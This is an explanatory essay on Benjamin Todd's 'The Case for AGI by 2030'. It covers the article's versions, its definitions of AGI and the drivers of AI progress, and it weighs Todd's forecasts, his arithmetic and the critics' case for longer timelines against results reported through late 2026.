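# Benjamin Todd's "The case for AGI by 2030" and its implications for careers

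## The article, its author and its main claim

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than one narrow job such as playing chess. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and what would count as AGI. In *The Case for AGI by 2030*, published in March 2025, Benjamin Todd tried to explain to newcomers why it might come within about five years. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, and his article opens the charity's guide to working on the risks of AI. He argued that the chance of AGI by 2030 is too large to dismiss, though he did not predict that it would arrive by then. He also argued that the years up to about 2030 matter more than those after.

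### Todd and 80,000 Hours

Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011. The name refers to the hours in a typical working life. The charity draws on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It offers free research, one-to-one advice, a job board and a podcast. By Todd's count, it reaches 4 million people a year and has helped more than 3,000 people move into more useful careers. Todd ran it for its first ten years and is now its president.

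80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In spring 2025, the charity announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that its new effort would go into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The announcement referred readers to Todd's article for the argument about timing. Todd told readers of the discussion site LessWrong that the article took him a couple of weeks to write.

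Todd studied physics and philosophy and has never worked as an AI researcher. He calls himself a non-expert, though he has written about AGI since 2014, when he thought it very unlikely to arrive within five years. After a LessWrong reader challenged his estimates of future models' training costs, he replied that some of the detail was getting beyond his expertise and that he saw his role as synthesising what experts say. Relying on other people's research has risks. In 2025 he cited a study which reported that an AI tool made leading materials scientists 80% faster at finding new materials, but he removed it after MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data.

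He also has interests in the matter. He advises Epoch AI, a research group whose data he uses throughout the article, and a hedge fund that focuses on AI. When one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines (a timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or something comparable will arrive), Todd answered that his investments were already heavily exposed to short timelines. His investments therefore favour the outcome he forecasts, though anyone can check his arithmetic.

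### The versions and their readers

80,000 Hours published the article on 21 March 2025. Todd put it on his Substack on 6 April and posted it to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum the same month. An audio version followed in May. In it, he reads the text and adds results that had come out since March, including tests of OpenAI's o3 model. Even the 2025 versions differ slightly. On the two forums, Todd opens by asking whether AGI could come by 2028, while in the recording he asks about 2030.

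The larger change came in October 2026, when 80,000 Hours published a thorough revision titled *Will we have AGI by 2030?* Todd updated the evidence, tightened the definition of AGI and replaced two scenarios for the future with three. That same month, Todd (2026) looked back at his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and used the new title for the 2025 text as well. A reference to the new title alone may therefore mean either version, and their numbers often differ.

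Todd wanted the piece to be accessible, and more balanced than *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI is near. One forum reader saw no use for it, except perhaps to people betting on the outcome. Todd replied that it was the first chapter of a guide for new audiences, and that in his experience people are most likely to take AI risk seriously when they believe powerful AI might come soon. He granted that saying AGI might be near could also alert people who would then help build it faster, but he expected the guide to increase the number of people working on safety by a larger proportion. He also thought it better to be open about his views than to manage the message that closely.

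The article is written to persuade and recruit, as its opening shows. Todd starts from the confident predictions of AI company leaders, and many readers accused him of believing their hype. He replied that he had set out to test those claims, not to rely on them. But he also gives the opposing case its own section and links to its better advocates. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours also sent its newsletter subscribers a piece on the reasons to expect a longer wait, which granted "a good chance" that AGI will not be here by 2030.

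### What counts as AGI

In 2025 Todd defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human level at most cognitive tasks. He was flexible about the wording because systems vary in capability and in the range of tasks they can handle, and he saw no natural point where "narrow" becomes "general". The restriction to cognitive tasks matters, though, because AI without robots could not automate a whole chain of production.

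By October 2026, 80,000 Hours' revised text defined AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The earlier definition required only that it match humans at most tasks. Todd does not use the stricter definition throughout the revised text. When he extrapolates the revenue of AI companies, by AGI he means AI that can do most remote work.

In 2025, two people could have agreed on everything a model could do and still disagreed about whether AGI existed, because they defined it differently. Todd compared two definitions that year. If AGI means reasoning better than almost anyone who has an hour to think, it was "basically here already". If it means doing almost all remote work better and more cheaply than a person, it may well take longer, because even a capable model faces many obstacles to doing a whole job, including regulation and managers' reluctance to let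 software make decisions.

Todd instead focuses his forecast on AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research. His rough threshold is the point at which researchers with AI tools are more than twice as productive as researchers without them. That would be like doubling the research workforce, and it might be enough to start a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. A fairly specialised system could reach this threshold. It might even do so before AI can manage ordinary office jobs, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and AI researchers know their own field best and face few barriers to using their own tools.

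This is a sensible target, but it is easier to reach than AGI on the 2026 definition. A reader may grant that AI will double researchers' output by 2030 and still doubt that it will beat people at almost all cognitive tasks by then. The feedback loop connects the two forecasts, so anyone who thinks the loop will be weak has to judge them separately.

### The claim itself

In every version, Todd concludes in nearly the same words that it is "clearly overconfident" to put the probability of AGI before 2030 below 10%. His own estimate is higher. In 2025 he treated the odds of AI having transformative effects by about 2030 as roughly even. In 2026 he said his probability of AGI before 2030 was "significantly higher" than 10%, and he put the probability of AGI by 2035 at over 50%.

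Todd's 10% threshold is lower than it may sound. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, a chance of about 2.2% a year from March 2025 would have been enough to reach 10% before 2030. At that rate, the total chance would not reach 50% until the second half of the 2050s, so somebody who expected AGI in mid-century could have accepted Todd's threshold without changing their mind. By October 2026, only a little over three years remained, so the same claim required a yearly chance above 3%, and under the stricter definition. Todd says his conclusion holds "whatever the exact definition", which is hard to reconcile with how much his own answers change with the definition.

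Todd uses a comparison to argue that a 10% chance is enough to act on. If 30% of experts thought a plane would explode and the other 70% thought it would be fine, a passenger should not conclude that it definitely won't explode. The comparison works because everybody knows how bad a plane explosion would be. The stakes of AGI need a separate argument, which Todd only sketches here, leaving most of it to later chapters of the guide.

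The second half of the thesis is that the years to about 2030 are decisive. Progress has depended on very fast growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and Todd argues that neither can keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. Either AI becomes good enough by around then to sustain its own progress, or progress slows and the chance of AGI in any given year falls. He therefore thinks the many people who spread their uncertainty about AGI evenly over the coming decades are mistaken. The two halves are separable, since a person can accept the 10% without believing that this period is decisive, or believe that it is and expect it to end without AGI.

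Todd opens the recording by saying he "definitely" doesn't think AGI by 2030 is guaranteed. In March 2025 his organisation, 80,000 Hours, called it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI "by 2030". After January 2026 it changed the phrase to "within the next decade". It explained in a note that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

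### Terms the argument uses

Todd's case rests on four ways of improving AI, along with one way of measuring the result. Each has a technical name.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns by predicting text. Given "Paris is the capital of", it assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives "France" a low probability, the training program adjusts the parameters to raise it, then moves on to the next of trillions of pieces of text. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes. Effective compute also counts the gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles its calculations and a new method makes each one three times as effective, effective compute rises sixfold.

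Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. In an earlier form, human raters picked the answers they found most helpful. The form that matters most to Todd uses problems with checkable answers. A model might work through 17 × 24 several times, writing out its steps, and the training program reinforces the attempts that end in 408. The method needs some correct attempts to reinforce, so it did little for reasoning before 2023, because models made so many mistakes that long chains of steps rarely came out right. It also needs a quick way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is available for arithmetic but mostly not for business strategy.

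Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question after it has been trained. A user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer before answering, or by running the same problem a hundred times and taking the most common answer. Neither method trains the model further, but both tend to improve its answers.

Agent scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks with many steps. It supplies a memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop. If a user asks for an app, the model makes a plan and uses the tools to write and run code. The scaffolding stores the results, the model uses them to revise its plan, and the loop repeats until the app works or the attempt fails. Without scaffolding, a chatbot could only advise a person doing the job by hand.

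METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, developed the measure, which is called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take experts an hour, its time horizon at 50% success is one hour. For September 2026, 80,000 Hours gives the best models a time horizon of over 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%.

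METR's tasks come mostly from coding, cybersecurity and AI engineering, where it is usually clear whether an attempt has worked. Much professional work has vague goals, depends on a lot of background knowledge, and can't be checked quickly. Todd thinks the strongest objection to his case is that AI may stay poor at these messier tasks.

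## Todd's argument for AGI by 2030

AI has improved mainly because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better ways to use it. Todd argues that both trends can continue until at least 2028. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace until then, it should be able to speed up AI research. After about 2030, he expects chips and researchers to become too scarce to sustain that pace, unless AI is doing much of the work.

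Todd's argument assumes that trends that have already lasted for years will continue for a few more, and it requires no new theory of intelligence. He traces recent progress to four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and agent scaffolding.

### Pretraining

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. Four years later, GPT-4 beat most high-school students on college entrance exams. Todd attributes most of that improvement to applying far more computing power to much the same techniques.

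By his figures, the training compute of leading models grew a little over fourfold each year. Companies spent 2.5 times as much each year, chips became 1.3 times as powerful, and engineers adapted them to AI work for another gain of 1.3 times (2.5 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 4.2). Meanwhile, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. The two gains multiply:

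4 × 3 = 12 times more effective compute each year

12⁵ ≈ 250,000 times more in five years

Todd gives the total as 300,000 and equates it with the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The match is loose, because four years at that rate gives only about 21,000. He projects a second leap of the same size, from GPT-4 to a model in about 2028. That model would need about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and algorithms about 300 times as efficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of such a model at about $10 billion, which Google or Microsoft could pay out of a year's profits.

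The projection matters because of scaling laws, the pattern in past data that each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a fairly steady gain on many tests. The argument has a deadline because steady gains require inputs that keep multiplying.

In 2025 Todd wrote that someone would have trained a model of this size by around 2028. In the revision that 80,000 Hours published in October 2026, he wrote only that it would be possible. He conceded that the growth of pretraining had slowed somewhat, which he attributed to companies finding better uses for their chips. He cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that pretraining still worked, saying it was well ahead of trend, probably because of a much larger pretraining run. That cause is uncertain, because *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes Anthropic crediting the gains it could identify to human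 research, and lists extra training compute only as another likely factor.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that compute has fallen further behind the trend than Todd's concession implies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. On Todd's figures, that is less than five times GPT-4's total, whereas three years of fourfold annual growth would have made it 64 times. The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

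This need not hurt Todd's case, because better algorithms could have made up the difference. If compute grew only fivefold in three years, or 1.7 times a year, algorithms would have had to improve about sevenfold a year to keep effective compute growing at 12 times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of sixfold. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score per model, C, and related it to training compute, F:

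C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But k came from only three families of models. One family implied a fourfold gain and another a twentyfold gain, and the full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. Algorithms may have filled the gap, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish that they did.

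Better evidence comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it isolates what pretraining contributes. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), OpenAI's published loss curve shows "remarkable acceleration" over about the past year. Pretraining is therefore still a strong driver of AI progress, though larger training runs may account for less of its recent gains than Todd assumed in his 2025 calculation.

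### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems took off in 2024, just as many commentators were reporting that AI progress had stalled. Todd's main example of the progress it produced is GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer and other people can't, even with half an hour on Google. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In late 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn a similar model into o1, which got 70% right, about the same as the PhDs.

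The method can also supply its own training data. Researchers give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and train the next model on the rest. That model can solve harder problems, its solutions become new training data, and so on.

A model can learn from its own output because the checker adds information that the model lacked, namely which attempts succeeded. The attempts kept for training also contain every step of the reasoning, which most text on the internet leaves out. Todd therefore thought that a shortage of human writing need not stop progress.

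In 2025 Todd also saw plenty of room to scale up reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million worth of compute on this stage for its R1 model, and the leading American companies could afford $1 billion. By 2026 much of that room was gone. Todd writes that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

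It is less clear how far the loop extends beyond mathematics and code. Todd notes that o1 also improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. He adds that a model can grade answers in fields such as business strategy, because judging a plan is easier than devising one. He says that, on the evidence so far, this works "at least a bit".

### Longer thinking and better agents

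Models that make fewer mistakes can usefully think for longer. Todd counts about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, as an hour of human thought. By that measure, GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute, and o1 for about an hour. In 2026, OpenAI's models produced over 100 billion tokens, or more than 1,000 years of human thought, while solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

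Buyers can therefore pay for abilities before they become cheap. Todd estimated in 2025 that a question that would cost $1 to answer in 2028 might cost $100,000 in 2026, which would be worth paying if the problem were valuable enough. A company can also have a model think at length, then train a new model to give the same answers immediately, and repeat the process starting from the better model. DeepMind used essentially this method to make its AlphaZero program superhuman at the board game Go within days.

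But longer thinking uses chips every time a model runs. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from extra thinking time, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, and companies can't increase thinking time that much again until manufacturers make many more chips.

Agents benefit from all of this because small improvements in reliability compound. Suppose that booking a hotel takes 20 steps and that one mistake ruins the booking. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its bookings. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%. Todd uses this calculation to explain why AI often seems useless at a kind of task until it suddenly becomes useful.

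The calculation leaves out agents' ability to notice and correct mistakes, and it treats every step as equally hard. If all steps were equally hard, the tasks a model completes half the time would be about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. In the September 2026 figures they are more than five times as long, at over 16 hours compared with about three. Some tasks evidently contain steps that a model repeatedly gets wrong, and greater reliability on other steps won't help it complete those tasks.

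In 2025 Todd called agents the most uncertain of the four drivers. They have since become far more useful, and companies now apply reinforcement learning to whole tasks as well as single problems. He also expects at least one new driver by 2030, since researchers look for another method when the current one starts to yield less, and have found one every year or two. Reasoning models fit that pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

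### From longer tasks to faster research

Todd relies most on METR's time horizon to turn these drivers into a forecast. In early 2025, the best models could do tasks that took experts just under an hour. This horizon had doubled every seven months before 2024 and about every four months since. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the slower rate gives about 86 hours by the end of 2028, or two working weeks. The faster rate gives about 2,400 hours, more than a year's work. Todd himself forecast a horizon of several weeks.

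In 2026 Todd extrapolated from the length of tasks AI could complete at the stricter standard of 80% success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, at 50% success, METR could put Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Growth from three hours in September 2026 to a working month of about 167 hours takes just under six doublings. If the length doubles every four months, it will reach a working month in August 2028, as Todd forecasts, but if it doubles every seven months, it will do so in early 2030, by which time he expects the bottlenecks to be slowing progress. His forecast therefore depends heavily on the faster trend continuing.

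Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability scores to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They used METR's data to convert the scores into task lengths, so any flaws in METR's tasks would also affect their forecast.

The 2026 revision adds an extrapolation from revenue. Frontier AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year, and their revenue had at least tripled annually for four years. Four more years of tripling would bring it to $8.1 trillion, close to the $10 trillion at which Todd thinks AI could probably do most remote work. In 2026 revenue was growing 5.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach $10 trillion in under three years.

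Todd calls the $10 trillion threshold an order-of-magnitude guess. He chose it because $1 trillion seemed too low and $100 trillion is close to world output. Revenue is harder to manipulate than a benchmark, since customers have to pay. But it can't keep tripling unless AI becomes able to do much more of the economy's work, which is the point in question. The extrapolation shows how soon AGI would arrive if growth continued, but adds little reason to think growth will continue.

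Todd's argument depends on these trends leading to AI that can do AI research. He thinks a model that can complete month-long tasks may be about as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and a company could run millions of copies. They could read the literature, generate thousands of ideas and test them in small experiments. He cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated that AI had already doubled the productivity of programmers at AI companies and that, on trend, the increase would reach twentyfold in 2028. In the group's model, a twentyfold increase would be enough to speed up AI progress noticeably. Todd thinks the resulting feedback loop could produce three to five years of progress in less than one.

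METR found signs that the loop may have begun. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the change. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

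In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist suggested another explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same one-off gain, reached a year later. If so, progress could continue at the faster rate without accelerating further, and Todd would still lack evidence of a feedback loop.

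### Why progress would slow after 2030

Todd bases his deadline on the inputs to AI progress, and in 2025 the first one he considered was money. A training run ten times larger than the $10 billion one would require hundreds of billions of dollars, on the scale of the Apollo programme, and the next tenfold increase would require trillions. By 2026 he was less worried about this, because at current rates AI companies could be earning trillions within one to three years.

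Electricity is a similar constraint in both versions. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%. Power stations take years to build, and regulation or a lack of skilled workers could delay them. But in 2026 Todd noted that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the usual price.

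Chips became the larger concern. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. In 2025 most of its advanced capacity went to mobile phones, and Todd thought TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips by switching production. By October 2026 AI chips used about half of that capacity. After one more doubling, further growth would depend on new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced ones.

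Todd thinks that from 2029, ASML might be able to support only about 20% annual growth in chip production. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, available computing power would grow about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), down from at least tripling each year. Todd acknowledges that trillions of dollars in revenue might pay for a way around this limit.

The number of researchers is harder to increase. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress requires the workforce to keep growing exponentially. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. Todd thinks the field can keep expanding until the end of the decade, but will then begin to run out of talented people unless AI can replace them.

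The two shortages also reinforce each other, because researchers need computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Part of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms may therefore exist only because training runs keep growing, though Davidson expects this to weaken a feedback loop only slightly.

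Todd's 2025 estimate of the slowdown contains a mistake. By his reckoning, the advance that separates GPT-4 from GPT-3 takes 2.5 years when compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple annually, but more than 14 when each grows by only 50%. But the two growth rates multiply:

3 × 3 = 9 times a year, or about 243 times in 2.5 years

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times a year, which reaches 243 times in about 6.8 years

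Counting only one of the two gives a figure near 14. The 2026 version is consistent with the corrected sum. Todd now writes that two years of progress would take three to five years if only compute slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply.

The correction weakens the claim that the years to 2030 are decisive. The 2025 figure implied that progress would slow to less than a fifth of its recent speed, but the corrected figure implies a little over a third. If AI had narrowly missed the threshold by 2030, it could still reach it only a few years later.

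### Todd's probabilities

In 2025 Todd described two possible futures, one in which AI has transformative effects by around 2030 and another in which progress slows and AI remains a useful tool. He gave them roughly equal odds, though his estimate for the first ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the day. He mentioned that AGI might instead arrive in the early 2030s, but didn't estimate the probability of that outcome separately.

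The 2026 revision has three:

| Scenario | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI has transformative effects within the next few years | 40% |
| Medium | Progress starts to slow, but AI gets there before 2036 | 30% |
| Other | Mostly a long wait, with AI still poor at ill-defined work | 30% |

Todd says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

Todd's 40% for the fast scenario is not directly comparable with his earlier 50%, so the difference does not show that he lowered his estimate. The medium scenario now covers cases that he previously had to fit into one of two categories. The 2026 figures also assume no major pause in AI development, which his earlier odds did not. The fast scenario has no exact end date, either. In one forecast he cites for it, AI automates programming between 2027 and 2030, then surpasses human experts at almost all cognitive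 tasks one to three years later, which could be as late as 2033. The 40% is therefore not his probability of AGI before 2030 under the stricter definition he adopted in 2026.

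## The case for longer timelines and the evidence since 2025

A reader can accept every trend Todd describes and still expect AGI to take decades. Most of those trends track performance on tasks that are easy to mark, and critics argue that most jobs consist of tasks that are harder to mark. They also dispute his choice of experts and some of his evidence. Results since March 2025 have supported Todd's view of the pace of progress, but they have not settled the dispute about jobs.

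### Work that is hard to check

According to the objection about jobs that Todd describes, AI will become superhuman at clearly defined tasks, but reinforcement learning is hard to apply to messy work, and the training data doesn't contain such work either. AI could therefore keep improving on benchmarks while remaining poor at deciding what a team should build.

In that case AI would raise productivity much less than you would expect from its benchmark scores. Todd's example is a software engineer who spends half her time coding and the other half working out what to build, coordinating with colleagues and understanding existing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so she gets only about 1.8 times as much done. Research may be even harder to speed up, because coming up with new insights is a prime example of messy work. If AI can't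 do that, people remain the bottleneck and the feedback loop never starts.

In Todd's 2025 version of this objection, models with these limits would not earn enough to justify training runs above $10 billion, so progress would slow sharply after about 2028. Revenue of about $100 billion a year has since made that version much less plausible. In the revision, 80,000 Hours puts the stall later, once AI has automated all the checkable work people do on computers.

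Todd replies that AI is also improving at messier tasks, at similar rates but from a lower base. If so, the weakness would delay AGI without preventing it, though the delay could be long. Suppose the messy tasks a model can complete are only a hundredth as long as the tidy ones. Closing that gap would take between six and seven doublings, or a little over two years if task length doubles every four months and almost four years if it doubles every seven. A low enough starting point would therefore push AGI past 2030 even if progress on messy work continued, as Todd's revision acknowledges.

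Todd's evidence for similar rates comes mainly from METR, which found them for the messier tasks in its suite and in other fields it measured. But METR can only include tasks it can score, so its suite probably leaves out the messiest work. Todd also cites rapid progress on GDPval, a test built from realistic office tasks, and a *New York Times* test in which most people preferred AI's writing to that of famous novelists. His most striking example is the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who said in January 2026 that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences and was garbage after that. By May, Griffin was saying that agents did in hours or days what had taken finance PhDs weeks or months. This is one executive's impression, but it concerns real commercial work.

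METR tested judgement more directly in November 2026, when it updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the critics' claim that AI's judgement is weak now. They can't show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding ability, because that would require repeating the same tests on later models.

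### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, offers another reason to expect a long wait. In December 2025 he argued that AI won't be able to learn most jobs without continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use. New employees become more useful over months as they learn how a company works and which mistakes to avoid. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use notes from earlier work but doesn't build up skill as a person does. Patel argues that AI would also have to learn from far fewer examples, and he thinks all this requires a larger breakthrough.

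Todd thinks that more pretraining, and models that can take in more text at once, may get far enough without one. He adds that people learn messy jobs with only a few decades of practice, so AI should be able to do the same in principle. This shows that the problem is solvable, but it isn't evidence that anyone will solve it by 2030.

Other critics doubt that thinking is the main constraint. Innovation may depend on people trying things out across the whole economy, in which case AI would first have to spread widely, with robots to do the physical work. Some tasks may also take years of real-world data to learn, however fast the model is. Todd thinks most of these obstacles can be overcome, but grants that they could delay AGI until the late 2030s.

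80,000 Hours calls Ege Erdil's essay *The case for multidecade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI, probably the most influential case against AGI arriving soon. On an Epoch AI podcast in 2025, Erdil gave a median estimate of about 35 years until economic growth exceeds 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Todd called Erdil one of the best advocates of longer timelines and linked to the podcast in his article.

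### Whose forecasts count

Todd opened the 2025 article by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expected very powerful AI within about five years. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said such executives were "outrageously motivated" to give early dates and compared them with the heads of tobacco companies. Another pointed out that Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving Teslas within about a year almost every year since 2015. Todd agreed that nobody should simply defer to the executives. But he thought companies were worth listening to about what their products would do in the next two or three years, just as it is worth asking the car industry how fast cars will be.

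His critics also saw a double standard. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave AI a 50% chance of automating all jobs by 2116. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2081 for AGI. Todd put little weight on both forecasts, and one reader asked why he had then quoted executives, who aren't trained forecasters either.

Todd discounted the surveys for several reasons. The superforecasters had answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and had badly misjudged how fast computing power would grow. The researchers contradicted themselves, since they also gave a 25% chance that AI would do all tasks better than people by 2032. In 2023 they expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python programs until 2025, though it probably already could. These are good reasons, but they don't explain why a sceptical reader should hear from the executives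 first.

The executives have nevertheless predicted recent progress more accurately than the people surveyed. In his October 2026 review, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most and researchers somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that advances the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. A survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI did so in September 2026.

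Some company forecasts were too low. One forum reader had noted that Anthropic's forecast of $34.5 billion in revenue for 2027 seemed small for a company about to build AGI. By September 2026, Anthropic was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

Many experts still expect AGI much later than Todd does, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges in the revision, although every group of forecasters has sharply shortened its timelines in the last few years. A poor record of predicting benchmark results doesn't prove that forecasters with longer timelines are wrong about jobs, which may change much more slowly.

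### The withdrawn materials study

Todd cited the study of materials scientists as evidence that AI was already speeding up science. A materials scientist on the forum accepted the study's data without questioning it but thought Todd's summary was too favourable. The tool was a specialised program that generated candidate materials, not a language model. The 80% gain applied only to the top tenth of researchers, and weaker researchers showed no clear improvement. Across the company, patents rose by about 40% and prototypes by 20%. Todd replied that he had specified top researchers and that the smaller gains were still meaningful.

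Neither of them suspected the data that MIT later disowned. Todd's forecast didn't depend on the study, so his calculations don't change. In the revision, he instead cites AI systems that have found hundreds of thousands of stable crystals and produced better weather forecasts.

Another reader questioned his use of mathematics benchmarks. Todd had reported that OpenAI's o3 could solve 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult test made by Epoch AI. Yet when researchers gave leading models the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, none scored above 5%. Todd pointed out that the researchers hadn't tested o3 and had graded whole proofs, whereas FrontierMath scores are based on final answers. The distinction mattered because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. It matters less now, because by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open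 problems.

### How Todd's forecasts have fared

Todd made rough extrapolations in the March 2025 article, then gave formal forecasts to an expert panel that August. The main figures in his review are:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Latest result in his review |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
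| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of frontier AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | About $100 billion in July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | 7% chance by December 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |

Todd was far too cautious about mathematics and programming tests. One reason is that he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated exponential growth in scores. On a steady exponential trend, if scores double from 2% to 4% in a year, they would also double from 10% to 20% in a year, but he tended to expect about 12%.

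His March 2025 guess for FrontierMath looks much better. He wrote that scores might reach anything from 50% to near-perfect by the end of 2026, and they did. He must have meant the original problems, because Epoch AI had not yet released Tier 4, a harder set. Todd doesn't say which problems his August forecast covered. If they were the same ones, he had become more pessimistic in five months, and his record depends heavily on which forecast a reader scores.

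Todd's most informative forecasting error was about open problems. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new insights, but in mathematics the gap was small. Because proofs can be checked, critics can accept this result and still doubt that AI will have good ideas in fields where checking is slow. His other large errors leave room for the same doubt, since they also came in fields with checkable answers.

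Todd's claim that his time-horizon forecast is on track is open to some doubt. By his account, models reached three hours in April 2026, yet the revised article still gives about three hours for September. The time horizon would have to double in the last four months of the year to reach six hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the newest measurements are also very uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and METR often has to guess how long they would take a person. Even so, Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that the forecast she had made that January was much too low.

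Revenue is the one measure where Todd may have been too optimistic. If revenue was still about $100 billion in October and grew at the 2026 rate of 5.5-fold a year, it would reach only about $150 billion by the end of December. That would be well above the $90 billion that superforecasters expected from OpenAI and Anthropic.

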